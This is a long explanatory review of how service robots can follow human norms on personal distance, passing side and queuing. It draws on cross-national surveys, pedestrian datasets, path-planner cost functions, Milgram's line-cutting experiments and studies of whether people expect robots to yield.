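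The ranking also depends on who the other person is. Preferred distances from strangers correlated at 0.69 with those from acquaintances, but only at 0.38 with those from people the respondents were close to. Romanians wanted the most space from strangers but were among those who stood nearest to people they were close to, at about 50 centimeters. Norwegians were in the middle for strangers and had the smallest average distance for people they were close to, about 40 centimeters.

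The researchers tested whether eight factors predicted these preferences. Women wanted 3.7 centimeters more distance from strangers than men did, and 2.7 centimeters more from acquaintances, although most earlier studies had found that women stood closer. Older people wanted more distance from acquaintances and close people, but by less than one centimeter per decade of age. For each additional degree of average annual temperature, people preferred to stand 0.8 centimeters closer to strangers and 1.3 centimeters farther from close people. The other factors, including disease, population growth and a country's level of development, had no clear effect.

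These effects are small. A ten-degree difference between two places corresponds to about 8 centimeters for strangers, compared with the 60-centimeter gap between Argentina and Romania. Eight factors and three distances made 24 tests, so one or two of the weaker results, such as those for sex, could be due to chance.

The worldwide averages in the article could also mislead an engineer looking for a default setting. The article gives them as 135 centimeters for strangers, 92 for acquaintances and 32 for close people, but these are identical to the intercepts in the statistical model, which are its predictions when every factor is set to zero. 32 centimeters can't be the worldwide average for close people, because it is below even Norway's average.

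Preferred distances also vary widely within a country. In Croatia, 614 participants wanted an average of 109 centimeters from strangers, with a standard deviation of 29, according to *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* If their answers followed a bell curve, about a third of them differed from the average by at least 29 centimeters. Some of this variation comes from personal history. Haim-Nachum, Sopp and colleagues (2024) found in *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances* that people maltreated as children preferred to keep friends and strangers farther away.

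Preferences can also change quickly. *COVID-19 and social distancing* (Croy, Heller and colleagues, 2024) compares nearly 14,000 answers from two surveys, one two years before the pandemic and the other in May and June 2021. Preferred distances rose by 54 percent, with increases in every country and for every type of relationship, yet participants also reported touching each other more. The data can't show how much of the increase has lasted since 2021. *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis* (Welsch, Wessels and colleagues, 2021) reports on 136 people in Germany who were questioned repeatedly during 2020. Their preferred distance rose and fell with the infection rate. A table of national averages from 2013 may therefore be out of date.

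The main limitation for a mobile robot is that participants imagined a conversation. Someone who wants a stranger to stop a meter away before talking may not mind a stranger walking past at half that distance. Participants also marked a drawing, and people may stand closer or farther apart in practice.

### How people pass each other in four countries

*ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a July preprint, describes a dataset of how people move, collected at eight sites in five countries: three in the United States, two in Japan, and one each in Singapore, Germany and Spain. The dataset contains 29.35 hours of sensor data from robots that people steered through crowds and 43.5 hours of overhead video of pedestrians. The video covers only seven of the sites, in four countries, because the Spanish team did not film from above. Software traced each person's path and people corrected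 the errors, which produced about 72,000 paths. The researchers plan to make the dataset public.

To find out which side people pass on, the researchers took every pair of moving pedestrians who came within four meters of each other and identified the moment when they were closest. They recorded where one person was relative to the other's direction of travel. When two people walking toward each other both keep right, for example, each is on the other's left as they pass. The researchers also averaged the distance between the two people for each direction to estimate personal space in front, behind and to the sides.

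Pedestrians in Germany and the United States strongly preferred to keep right. In Singapore and at the Japanese science museum, they tended to keep left in open areas and wide corridors, but this preference was weaker than the one in Germany and the United States, and weaker still in narrow corridors. Crowding is a plausible explanation. The sites in Singapore and Japan were denser, and their pedestrians were more often closest to someone directly ahead or behind, which suggests that they were following each other in lanes. People in a lane follow it even when it isn't on their usual side. Narrowness alone can't explain the weaker preference, because people in the narrow corridors at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh still kept right.

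The distances differed less than the survey might suggest. In open areas, people kept similar distances in front of them at all the sites, with slightly less in Germany and slightly more in the United States. In corridors, the distance in front was close to 2.5 meters in the United States and Singapore. People left less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing differences in side distance to culture, because corridors counted as "narrow" may differ in width.

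Their method also blurs the distances. Two people who cross a square three meters apart and never notice each other count as an interaction, while a pair that stays more than four meters apart is left out. The definition also doesn't exclude friends walking side by side. So the averages are useful for comparing sites, but a robot shouldn't use them as minimum distances.

The effect of country is hard to separate from other differences between the sites. Seven of the eight are university campuses, where most people are young, and the eighth is the science museum in Japan, where visitors slow down to look at the exhibits. All the German data come from outdoor areas. The United States, Singapore and Japan each have only one narrow-corridor site, so any corridor comparison between them is a comparison of three buildings. Almost three-quarters of the paths come from two sites, the museum and the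 National University of Singapore.

The evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that culture and general features of a location affect walking speed more than layout does. Speeds were similar in the corridors and open areas of a given site, which suggests that layout matters little but doesn't show how much of the remaining variation is due to culture. The result for passing side is more convincing because it matches a known difference in traffic rules and is consistent across all three American sites.

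### Predicting pedestrians in unfamiliar places

Many robots predict where nearby people will walk before choosing a path, so a model trained in one place may predict less accurately in another. Marpally and colleagues trained five prediction models on ETH and UCY, two older, mostly outdoor datasets with only about 42 minutes of video between them. Each model received 3.2 seconds of a person's path and produced 20 predictions of the next 4.8 seconds, and the researchers scored the best one. The table shows the distance in meters between the predicted and real end points. The figures for the older datasets come from scenes the researchers left out of training.

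| Model | ETH and UCY | ACME | ACME, moving people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGAN (2018) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| AgentFormer (2021) | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| SGNet (2022) | 0.48 | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| TUTR (2023) | 0.44 | 0.59 | 1.09 |
| MoFlow (2025) | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.06 |

The last column gives the fairer comparison because almost everyone in the older datasets is walking, whereas ACME includes many people standing still, who are easy to predict. For moving people in ACME, the error at the end point was on average 0.72 meters larger than on the older datasets. A one-meter error is enough to put a person on the wrong side of a corridor.

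Unfamiliar customs may account for only part of this. ACME also has more indoor scenes, and the researchers do not break down the errors by country. In a separate test, they gave camera images to ViNT, a model that chooses a robot's path, and measured how far its end points were from those of the human operators. The error was 0.85 meters on ACME and 0.46 on SCAND, a dataset ViNT had trained on. But it was 0.83 on MuSoHu, another dataset of people walking in public places, so much of the difference may come from unfamiliar data in general.

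### How a planner represents personal space

A planner can treat personal space as a cost that is highest where a person is standing and falls with distance. It adds up this cost along each possible path, combines it with the length of the path, and picks the path with the lowest total. A common choice is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, function:

C(x, y) = A × exp(−x²/(2L²) − y²/(2W²))

Here x is the robot's distance in front of the person, negative if the robot is behind, and y is its distance to one side. A is the cost at the person's position. L sets how quickly the cost falls along the person's line of travel, and W sets how quickly it falls to the sides. Directly beside the person, the cost is 61 percent of A at a distance of W and 14 percent at twice that distance. A larger W therefore makes the robot leave more room as it passes.

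Personal space can be asymmetrical. A planner can use a larger L in front of a walking person than behind, which makes the robot less likely to cut across their path. It can also encode the passing side by using different values of W for the person's left and right. Where people keep right, an oncoming robot should pass on the person's left, so W should be larger on the person's right to steer the robot away from that side. For a country where people keep left, an engineer only has to swap the two values.

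Suppose a robot meets a person walking down the middle of a corridor 2.5 meters wide, in a country where people keep right. The robot's center must stay at least 0.35 meters from the wall, so it can pass at most 0.9 meters from the center of the person. A is 1, and the engineer has set the planner to reject any path on which the cost rises above 0.1. With a short-distance setting, W is 0.4 meters on the person's left and 0.6 meters on the right. With a long-distance setting, both values are 50 percent larger.

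| Setting | Cost at 0.9 m on the person's left | Cost at 0.9 m on the person's right | Distance needed on the left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short distance | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.86 m | Passes on the person's left |
| Long distance | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.29 m | Stops |

The distance needed is the y at which the cost falls to 0.1, or W × √(2 ln 10) ≈ 2.15W. With the short-distance setting, the robot moves to its right and passes close to the wall. With the long-distance setting, the cost is too high on both sides, so it stops.

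National averages for conversation distance would cause the same problem if an engineer used them as minimum passing distances. Argentina's average of 80 centimeters would fit in this corridor, but Romania's 140 would not, even though Romanians do pass each other in corridors.

### The freezing robot problem

The robot in the example has run into the freezing robot problem, in which a planner rejects every available path because each one takes the robot too close to someone. The term comes from 2010 work by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause. Crowds make the problem worse, since the areas the robot has to avoid begin to overlap and close the gaps between people. Uncertain predictions also make it worse, because a robot that can't predict where a person will be in three seconds has to avoid everywhere they might be. The robot then stands still in the middle of a busy passage, which inconveniences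 everyone, as travelers found with the halting airport robots.

Letting the distance depend on the space available, as it did for the pedestrians in ACME, is better than reducing it everywhere. A fixed distance short enough for a packed corridor would bring the robot needlessly close to people in an empty hall. The planner can also treat the distance as a preference instead of a strict limit. In the example, the robot would then pass on the person's left at 0.9 meters even with the long-distance setting, unless the planner rated waiting as better.

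The planner in the example also assumed that the person would keep walking down the middle. If the person moved 40 centimeters toward the wall on their right, the robot would have 1.3 meters, which is just enough. People usually make room. In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020) watched 54 pairs of colleagues cross in the narrow aisles of a mock store in their laboratory in Japan, with one acting as a clerk and the other as a customer. In 99 of the 108 individual cases, the person stepped to one side, kept moving forward and turned their body just before the two met. The clerk usually turned first, to give the customer priority.

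Senft and colleagues programmed a robot to do the same. It steps aside when a person is within four meters and turns its body by 60 degrees when they are 1.8 seconds from meeting. The 23 participants who walked past it preferred a robot that turned, and they rated it as warmer if it kept moving instead of stopping. The robot picks its side based on where the person is and ignores the local convention. This works well when the person has already moved over, but provides less guidance when they are walking down the middle.

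A robot can also ask for room. In Singapore and Spain, the people steering the ACME robots could play three recorded phrases. They used "Excuse Me" and "Please Give Way" mainly when crowds blocked the robot, and "Attention, Robot Here" where people might not have noticed it, such as at blind corners. Speaking can get a robot moving when it would otherwise freeze, though it would be out of place in a library. All these settings depend on whether people want the same distance from a robot as from a person.

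### Changing a robot's manners without retraining it

Engineers can adjust a hand-written cost function by changing a few numbers, but many newer robots use a learned model, whose behavior is fixed by its training. The owner of a robot that has learned to keep right may have to retrain it before using it in Japan. To avoid retraining, a robot can use a vision-language model to evaluate each possible movement against a written prompt, which the owner can reword for local conventions.

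The *SoGuDiff* system (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, September 2026) instead gives the motion model four settings that an operator can change at any time. They control how much distance the robot keeps, which side it passes on, how readily it yields, and how strongly it avoids moving through groups. Each setting runs from −1 to 1. For passing side, 1 means keeping right, −1 means keeping left, and 0 means no preference.

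The motion model is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a path remains. It learned from paths chosen by a conventional planner whose cost function was based on documented norms. The planner tried to keep an area clear around a person, with a radius based on Hall's zones that ranged from about 0.5 meters at the lowest distance setting to 3.7 meters at the highest. Each training path varied only one of the four settings.

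To apply the settings, the system estimates the noise in the path several times at each step, first from the scene alone and then from the scene plus each setting in turn. With the weights used in the tests, it combines the estimates as follows:

guided estimate = E(scene) + Σ wᵢ × [E(scene, setting i) − E(scene)]

E is the model's estimate of the noise, and the difference in brackets is the effect of one setting. The weights wᵢ always add up to 5 and are split equally among the settings in use, so a setting used alone has a weight of 5, while three used together have a weight of 1.67 each. A separate program then adjusts the chosen path to fit the robot's speed limits and checks that it stays clear of obstacles. If the program can't find an acceptable version, the robot stops.

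Schaible and colleagues tested the system in 500 simulated scenes, such as corridors, crossings and walking groups. Clearance in the table is the distance to the nearest pedestrian, averaged over the trip. The side score runs from −1 (always keeps left) to 1 (always keeps right).

| Settings | Clearance | Side score | Trips that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neutral | 2.38 m | 0.07 | 4% |
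| Most distance | 3.28 m | 0.23 | 5% |
| Least distance | 2.27 m | −0.15 | 0% |
| Keep right | 2.59 m | 0.76 | 0% |
| Keep left | 2.55 m | −0.71 | 0% |
| Most distance, keep left, yield least | 2.49 m | −0.25 | 0% |

Each setting works well alone, but combining them weakens their effects. If every pass counts as either 1 or −1, a robot set only to keep left does so about 85 percent of the time. When it is also set to keep the most distance and yield the least, this falls to about 62 percent, and most of the extra clearance disappears. This is a serious drawback because adapting a robot to a new country would usually mean changing several norms at once. An operator in Tokyo who wanted a robot to keep left and leave plenty of room could not rely on it to do either.

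In a second set of 500 scenes with random crowds, the neutral version reached its goal 99 percent of the time and was faster than all ten other planners tested. It spent 6.7 percent of the time within 1.2 meters of someone, compared with 4.8 percent for the planner that intruded least. The simulated pedestrians avoided each other but not the robot, which made the test harder than real life in one respect. Schaible and colleagues acknowledge that high distance settings can still make the robot freeze in dense crowds.

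They also ran the system on a real wheeled robot, which reproduced the different styles without a collision, but they did not ask anyone how it felt to meet the robot. They list selecting the settings automatically as a next step. Until then, an operator must enter the right values for each place, or the robot must infer them, for example by watching which side people keep to.

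## How do queues work, and do they work the same way everywhere?

Strangers in a line keep order themselves, and the person directly behind an intruder is the most likely to object. Most of the evidence for this comes from New York. Researchers have measured very little about how queuing differs between countries, though stereotypes about which nations queue well are common. In most tests, robots can now find the end of an ordinary line and stop behind the last person. They have more trouble when the gaps between people are uneven, and a camera image can't show who is next in a waiting room where people sit wherever they like.

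### Taking turns and holding places

The basic rule of a line is first come, first served. The psychologist Leon Mann, who studied overnight lines for football tickets in Melbourne, described it in 1969 as a form of distributive justice because it favors the people who have waited longest. The rule works surprisingly well without officials. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) notes that theories of informal order usually rely on close-knit groups whose members can punish each other, whereas people in a line are mostly strangers.

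In *Cutting in Line*, Allon and Hanany (2012) used game theory to work out when self-interested customers would stick to the order in which they arrived. In their model, a customer can try to cut in, and the people already waiting can accept or refuse. If customers meet only once, first come, first served is the only stable outcome, because anyone who lets an intruder in waits longer and gets nothing in return.

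Customers who meet repeatedly can do better than strict order. Suppose one customer needs ten minutes at the counter, the next needs one, and both dislike waiting equally. In their original order, the second waits ten minutes for the first. If they swap, the first waits one minute for the second. Everyone can gain in the long run by letting people with quick or urgent requests go first, as long as they return to strict order when somebody abuses the favor. Allon and Hanany mention a pediatrician in Haifa whose sign asked patients to let urgent cases jump the line. By contrast, people waiting for the first iPhones did not tolerate cutting.

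Real people are less calculating than the customers in the model. In a 2006 field experiment that Allon and Hanany describe, Felix Oberholzer-Gee offered people in line money to let a stranger go ahead of them. More people agreed when the offer was higher, but most of those who agreed did not take the money.

People in an overnight line also need a rule about absence, because nobody can stand there all night without a break. *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues, 2014) summarizes Mann's study of this problem. Early on August 15, 1967, about 10,000 people were waiting in 22 lines at the Melbourne Cricket Ground, and Mann's nine assistants interviewed 216 of them. Some people waited in shifts, with one person holding up to four places.

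| Position in line | People interviewed | Belonged to a shift system | Had seen a hostile response to someone pushing in | Considered place-holding permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 | 95 | 39% | 46% | 25% |
| 110–200 | 82 | 23% | 33% | 35% |
| 210–330 | 39 | 25% | 27% | 24% |

Near the front of the queue, more people belonged to a shift system than thought place-holding was permissible. Their behavior seems to have differed from what they considered acceptable, unless they didn't consider organized shifts to be place-holding. People near the front also reported more hostility, perhaps because more intruders tried to cut in there or because those already in the queue had been watching for longer.

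### Who objects when someone cuts in

In 1978, Stanley Milgram had his graduate students cut into lines in New York for a study published in 1986. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, a student stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here," and left after a minute or as soon as someone objected. The students did this in 129 lines according to PsyBlog, or 120 according to Krawczyk and colleagues.

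In each trial, one or two students cut into the queue. In some trials, one or two other students posing as customers were already standing just behind the spot where the intruders cut in, and they did not react. The table shows how often real customers objected, by where they stood relative to the intruders.

| Intruders | Silent students behind them | Directly ahead | First behind | Second behind | Third behind |
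|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 23% | 36% | 14% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 13% | (student) | 17% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 5% | (student) | (student) | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 22% | 87% | 44% | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | (student) | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | (student) | (student) | 15% |

Objection rates dropped steeply after the first person behind the intruder, even though the intruder delayed everyone behind by the same amount. This means people weren't objecting only because of the delay. Customers directly ahead of the intruder lost nothing, but they still objected more often than those three places behind.

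The trials with silent students show that objections depend heavily on the person right behind the intruder. Only 17 percent of those standing behind one silent student challenged a single intruder. If the duty to object had simply passed to the next customer, about 36 percent would have done so. Customers farther back may have taken the silence to mean that the newcomer had a right to be there. With about 20 trials in each condition, though, the smaller percentages represent only a few people.

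Most objections were mild. Someone objected verbally in 21 percent of the lines and with stares or gestures in 15 percent. In 10 percent, someone responded physically, from tapping the intruder on the shoulder to pushing them out.

The jump from 36 to 87 percent with a second intruder may partly reflect where the trials took place. *Revisiting Milgram's 1978 "Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines" Experiment*, a book chapter based partly on the students' original reports, shows that 18 of the 23 trials with two intruders and no silent students took place at the Grand Central ticket counter, where people had trains to catch. The 22 trials with a single intruder were spread over eight locations, some of them more relaxed. The lines at Grand Central also tended to be longer, which may also have affected the results.

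In a 1992 experiment at the same station, which the chapter also describes, Schmitt and colleagues tested whether customers reacted differently to a line-cutter when people were waiting behind them. A member of the research team cut in directly ahead of one customer, with 30 trials in each of four conditions. Customers at the end of the line reacted 37 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for customers with two people behind them. When the newcomer pretended to be joining a friend, the rates fell to 10 and 13 percent.

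People seem to object to queue-jumpers partly on behalf of those behind them. Researcher France Leclerc told the Los Angeles Times in *Reading Between the (Long) Lines* (1992) that the person right behind an intruder feels a lot of pressure because others expect them to speak up. Her team also found that people minded much less when the service provider caused the delay, such as when a bank teller closed for a break.

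Some people care about the order of a line even when an intruder doesn't delay them. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked fans in overnight lines about imagined intrusions. According to the British Psychological Society, 206 fans in Atlanta said they would be equally upset whether someone pushed in ahead of them or behind them. Milgram's customers acted differently, but his students recorded what people did rather than how they said they would feel, and someone can be annoyed by an intrusion and still leave it to others to object.

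### How much is known about differences between countries

There is little cross-national evidence on queues. Mann worked in Melbourne, and Milgram and Schmitt worked in New York. The findings from the two cities can't be compared, because Mann relied on interviews and the others staged intrusions. The large international surveys of everyday norms and personal space did not cover queues.

One controlled comparison, *Jumping the queue* (Karakostas, Grimm and Drichoutis, 2025), had Greek and German participants play a laboratory game in which they could pay a bribe to move up a line or a counter-bribe to keep their place. Some groups were all Greek or all German, and others were mixed. But the game concerns bribery in public services, so it provides little evidence about how Greeks and Germans behave in ordinary queues, such as at a bakery.

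Most other accounts are impressions. Darden School of Business' *Waiting in Line Around the World* cites an Israeli saying that "the shy always lose" and suggests that people in countries with a growing middle class may be becoming less eager to cut in line. Quartz's *A global guide to queuing philosophies, from Wimbledon to São Paulo* reports that Italians consider themselves bad at queuing but jump the line no more than people elsewhere. This is a useful warning about stereotypes, but it is also a journalist's judgment rather than a count.

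Rules about who goes first could matter more to a robot than a country's general reputation for queuing. Legally Sociable's *Waiting in line across cultures* (2012) relays remarks by the sociologist David Gibson, some of them anecdotal, including that women and elders go first in Pakistan. Where people follow such a rule, a robot that insisted on arrival order would be rude even if it never cut in line.

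There seem to be no comparable figures across countries for how often people cut in line, how far apart they stand, or how widely they use numbered tickets or separate lines for particular groups. Without reliable data to program into a robot, engineers would do better to have it follow local cues. If there is a ticket machine by the door, for example, the robot should take a number and watch the display, and it doesn't matter where it stands.

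### How a robot joins a line

A robot joining a queue has to work out who is in line, who is last, and where to stop. Positions alone can be ambiguous, because three people standing a meter apart may be waiting or chatting. Body orientation helps, since people in a line mostly face the same way, while people in a conversation face each other.

Planners from the late 2010s solved only part of the problem. In *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation* (2018), a conventional planner drove the robot straight to a desk, past everyone waiting in line. The new planner took it to the end of the line, but the researchers had chosen that point by hand. They suggested automating the choice by fitting a straight line through everyone the robot detected and picking a point behind the last person. The planner in *Socially-Aware Navigation* (2019) guided a real robot to the end of a line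 at a doorway.

A robot also has to move up as the line advances. Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2024), in *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning*, trained a neural network to draw a U-shaped barrier around a line on the robot's map. The closed end of the U blocks the counter from the front and the arms block it from the sides, so the robot can only approach from behind. The space between the arms is too narrow for the robot to overtake anyone, so it has to wait behind the last person and follow the line forward. The planner still needs to know where the counter is.

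Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should I Join?*, developed a system that needs only an instruction, such as "the queue in front of the vending machine", and a camera image with depth measurements. It works as follows:

1. A detector finds the people in the image, and the system places them on a map of the floor.
2. The system repeatedly splits them into smaller groups based on the distances between them, which produces a list of candidate groups.
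3. A model scores how well each candidate matches the instruction, and the system keeps the best one.
4. A second model, trained on 10,000 simulated groups, uses the members' positions and orientations to score each free spot on the floor. The robot heads for the best spot.

The researchers tested the system on 42 real scenes, of which 15 showed lines, 15 conversations and 12 audiences. For a line, a valid position was 0.5 to 1.2 meters from the last person, and a valid heading was within 30 degrees of the line's direction. The table combines the results for all the scenes.

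| Method | Valid position | Valid heading | Both valid | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, shown examples | 57% | 89% | 54% | 28 s |
| GPT-5.5, shown examples | 61% | 91% | 60% | 49 s |
| Hand-written rules, given the correct group | 71% | 83% | 64% | – |
| Fang and colleagues' system | 90% | 97% | 90% | 1.1 s |
| The same system, given the correct group | 96% | 98% | 95% | – |

The general-purpose models identified the right people about as accurately as the specialized system. They were much worse at choosing a spot on the floor at the right distance, so their main problem was positioning rather than understanding what a line is. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

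The test applies the same range of distances everywhere. In the pharmacy from the first section, if the man at the counter had been the last person in line, a robot that stopped half a meter behind him would have passed the test but could have overheard him.

Fang and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot. It joined a stationary line in four of five trials, and did the same in four of five trials when another person joined the line while the robot was approaching. To avoid reacting to every passer-by, the robot changed its target only if the newcomer still appeared to belong to the line after three consecutive camera frames. A version that used GPT-5.5 to choose the spot succeeded in two of the five trials with a newcomer, both times only because it had aimed more than 1.5 meters behind the line and the newcomer happened to stand in the gap.

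These trials ended once the robot had taken its place, so they did not test what it should do if someone then steps in front of it. The person may be cutting in, joining a friend or returning to a place that somebody held for them, and people react very differently to these cases. The robot would also be directly behind that person, where people expect an objection to come from. If it stayed silent, the people behind it might be less likely to speak up, as happened with Milgram's silent students. A sensible compromise would be to ask a question, like one of the mildest objections Milgram's students heard, "Um … are you waiting to buy a ticket?" However, people may not accept such a question from a machine, or let a robot hold a place for its owner.

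### Lines with no visible shape

Fitting a straight line to people's positions fails when the queue bends around a pillar. Krawczyk and colleagues cite work by Gibson showing that an obstacle can split a line in two and leave a newcomer with several possible places to stand. Uneven spacing is a problem for newer methods too. In one of the scenes where Fang and colleagues' system failed, a customer was standing at twice the usual distance from the others. The system forms its candidate groups by distance, so the correct group may not have been among the candidates.

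In some shops and waiting rooms, people sit or stand anywhere, and each new arrival asks who is last and remembers that person. A robot couldn't work out the order from where people are or which way they face, so it would have to ask aloud, recognize the person who answered even after they changed seats, and reply when the next arrival asked. It should also find out whom the person ahead of it is following, in case the person ahead leaves before their turn.

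## Do people expect a robot to follow the same norms as a person?

People expect a robot to be polite, keep its distance and wait its turn, much as they would a person, but many also expect it to give way whenever its task conflicts with theirs. Most experiments that compare cultures are small, and their results don't always match surveys of how people treat each other. There is even less evidence on whether people would let a robot stand in line for an absent owner.

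### Social actors or servants

Some researchers hold that people treat machines as social actors and apply human norms to them. This position goes back to 1994, when researchers argued that people's interactions with computers are fundamentally social. *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) recounts later findings that people attribute a gender or personality to computers and robots. The media equation is the broader idea that people respond to media and machines as they do to other people. In *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (2025), a study of service robots in Dubai, a participant said that delivery robots have eyes "because people want it". If this position is right, engineers can take norms from surveys of people and program them into robots.

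The other position is that people expect robots to follow separate norms, above all to yield. Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, suggest that people see robots as subordinate by default and so expect them always to give way. They cite a survey of 28 people in which 79 percent wanted a household robot to be an assistant, 45 percent wanted a servant, and fewer than 20 percent wanted a friend. Opinions about delivery robots were more divided in *More than just a Tool* (2024). Of its 12 participants, six were open to such a robot having a social role, seven thought the robot's deliveries should take priority, and four thought service robots should always follow human commands.

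The difference matters most when a person and a robot want the same thing. In an online experiment by Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 335 people watched an animated delivery robot arrive at an elevator that was too small to share. A text had described the robot as either submissive or assertive. The robot asked for priority, either politely or with a command, and then either went in first or waited for the next ride. Participants accepted the robot less when it gave a command or went in first. If it asked politely, most were willing to let it go first, but only when the text had described it as assertive.

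Participants answered questions about a scene on a screen, and 93 percent of them had no experience with robots. The researchers had also planned to compare the robot with a human, but left this for a follow-up study because of problems with the method. The experiment therefore shows that people object to a pushy robot, but not whether they would accept the same conduct from a person.

In earlier experiments that the researchers review, people were less likely to comply when a robot asked for priority than when a human did. They were also less willing to help a robot, even when its task was more urgent. But in a simulation described in *The Human Behind the Robot*, participants stepped aside for robots on urgent tasks even though doing so hurt their own performance. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023), which considers when people could justifiably defend themselves against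 a robot, treats it as an open question whether people expect robots to follow human norms.

The two positions may differ less than they seem to. Guests expect a hotel porter to let them into the elevator first, and a porter in a hurry would be wise to ask politely to go first. "Always yield" could therefore be a human norm for service staff that people extend to robots. Unlike a delivery robot, though, a porter is sometimes off duty and can then take the elevator like anyone else.

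### How close people stand to a robot

Distance is easier to compare because researchers can measure it. *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020) reports that most participants in earlier trials stayed within Hall's personal zone, 0.45 to 1.2 meters, when they interacted with a robot. *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which people who walked with the humanoid robot Pepper kept about the same distance from it as they would from a person.

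*Come Closer* (2023) concludes instead that its results contradict the media equation, and it proposes separate zones for robots. The researchers recorded people who spontaneously approached a stationary robot receptionist. Those who spoke to it stood 0.41 to 1.47 meters away, and those who responded without speaking stood 0.23 to 2.08 meters away. The researchers reasoned that these distances don't match Hall's social zone, but their conclusion seems too strong. The distances would contradict the media equation if the same people had stood farther from a human receptionist, but comparing them with Hall's figures can't establish that. The distances for people who spoke also largely overlap with the personal zone, as in the earlier trials.

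### Experiments that compare cultures

*Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots* (Eresha, Häring and colleagues, 2013) compared 12 Arab and 12 German participants. In one task, each participant imagined two robots having a friendly conversation and placed one of them at a comfortable distance from the other. In another, participants placed the robot and then joined the conversation themselves. The robots were 56 centimeters tall and did not move or speak. The table gives the average distances.

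| Distance | Arab participants | German participants |
|---|---|---|
| Between two robots talking alone | 40 cm | 42 cm |
| Between the two robots when the participant joined | 60 cm | 59 cm |
| Between the participant and the robots | 66 cm | 86 cm |

Arab participants stood 20 centimeters closer to the robots than Germans did. That is a large effect, about 0.85 standard deviations, but with 12 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from almost nothing to 40 centimeters. Both groups left the same space between the robots, so neither group seems to have expected robots to keep its own culture's distances from each other.

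In a follow-up experiment with mostly the same people, two robots walked up to each participant, said hello and continued in gibberish. They stopped 65 centimeters away in one trial and 85 in the other. Half of the Germans and half of the Arabs preferred the shorter distance, and the rest preferred the longer one. About half the participants had not noticed the difference, and two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack them. Among those who did notice, five of six Arabs and four of seven Germans preferred the distance that matched their own group, but these numbers are too small to establish a preference. Anxiety about robots mattered more than group, as people who preferred the longer distance had scored higher on a questionnaire about negative attitudes toward robots (3.68 compared with 2.75), whichever group they belonged to.

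*Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014) reports a larger study, an online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina. Respondents preferred a robot that stayed out of people's intimate space, as a person would. Chinese respondents accepted closer approaches than Americans did, while Argentinians answered much like Americans. Hall's theory of contact cultures predicts the opposite. In the 42-country survey, Argentinians accepted the shortest distances from strangers, so a designer who relied on that human data would have expected them to welcome a closer approach from a robot. However, the two surveys used different questions and different respondents.

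Eresha and colleagues summarize a 2009 experiment in which Rau and colleagues had a robot make recommendations to Chinese and German participants, either explicitly or implicitly. Chinese participants found the robot more likable, trustworthy and credible when it used the implicit style, while Germans were less likely to accept its recommendations. This supports the idea that people trust a robot more if it follows their own culture's norms, but the experiment tested only one norm and two nationalities. Greetings such as a bow or a handshake might have a similar effect, but as of 2013 very few researchers had tested how people respond to a robot whose language and gestures come from another culture.

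All these experiments use nationality or a broader label as a stand-in for culture. "Arab" is especially broad. Eresha and colleagues expected Arabs to stand close, but Saudis wanted some of the longest distances from strangers in the 42-country survey. People of different nationalities also differ in ways other than culture. Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age* notes that people in Japan see many robots in public, and that the effects of this are hard to separate from those of Japanese culture. A difference between Japanese and German participants might therefore shrink as robots become more common in Germany.

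Robots still attract attention because they are new. Ethologists at the Hungarian university ELTE (2026) found that visitors at public events noticed a robot server more often than a human one and took candy from its tray faster. CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* reported in October 2026 that pedestrians in Manhattan had stopped short at the sight of a humanoid robot. People who meet the same robot every morning may come to expect different manners from it.

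### Who made way at the airport

People say in surveys that robots should yield, but in the airport videos that Brown and colleagues analyzed, mostly people yielded. The travelers in line at the café, for example, treated the robot's heading as a request to pass, as they might have for someone pushing a cart. When the robot stopped anyway, the second person in line moved again to widen the gap. Among pedestrians, stepping aside also signals the other person to adjust in turn, but the robots did not respond to that signal.

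The robots also failed to recognize when people were together. Pedestrians usually avoid walking between companions, and they can tell that a parent and child are together even when the two are some distance apart. Brown and colleagues note that people understand what others are doing partly from their own experience. Anyone who has kept an eye on their luggage knows what a bag at a stranger's feet means, but a robot has no such experience.

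Recognizing groups would not have been enough, because how people use a place can change within minutes. One robot was sweeping around a closed gate without disturbing anyone when a plane arrived and passengers started coming out. It drove into the crowd and got stuck behind a luggage trolley, in the passengers' way, until a supervisor drove it off. Brown and colleagues want robots to take account of what people are doing in a place and to make their intentions clear. For example, a robot at an elevator should stand where people can see that it is waiting.

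The travelers may have walked around the robots without accepting that the robots had priority. Nobody can negotiate with a machine that does not respond, so walking around it is often the quickest solution. *The Human Behind the Robot* cites earlier research in which a cleaning robot at a train station asked passers-by to step aside, and most people did not find such assertiveness acceptable. A company that counted how many people moved out of its robots' way would be measuring how accommodating people are rather than whether they approve.

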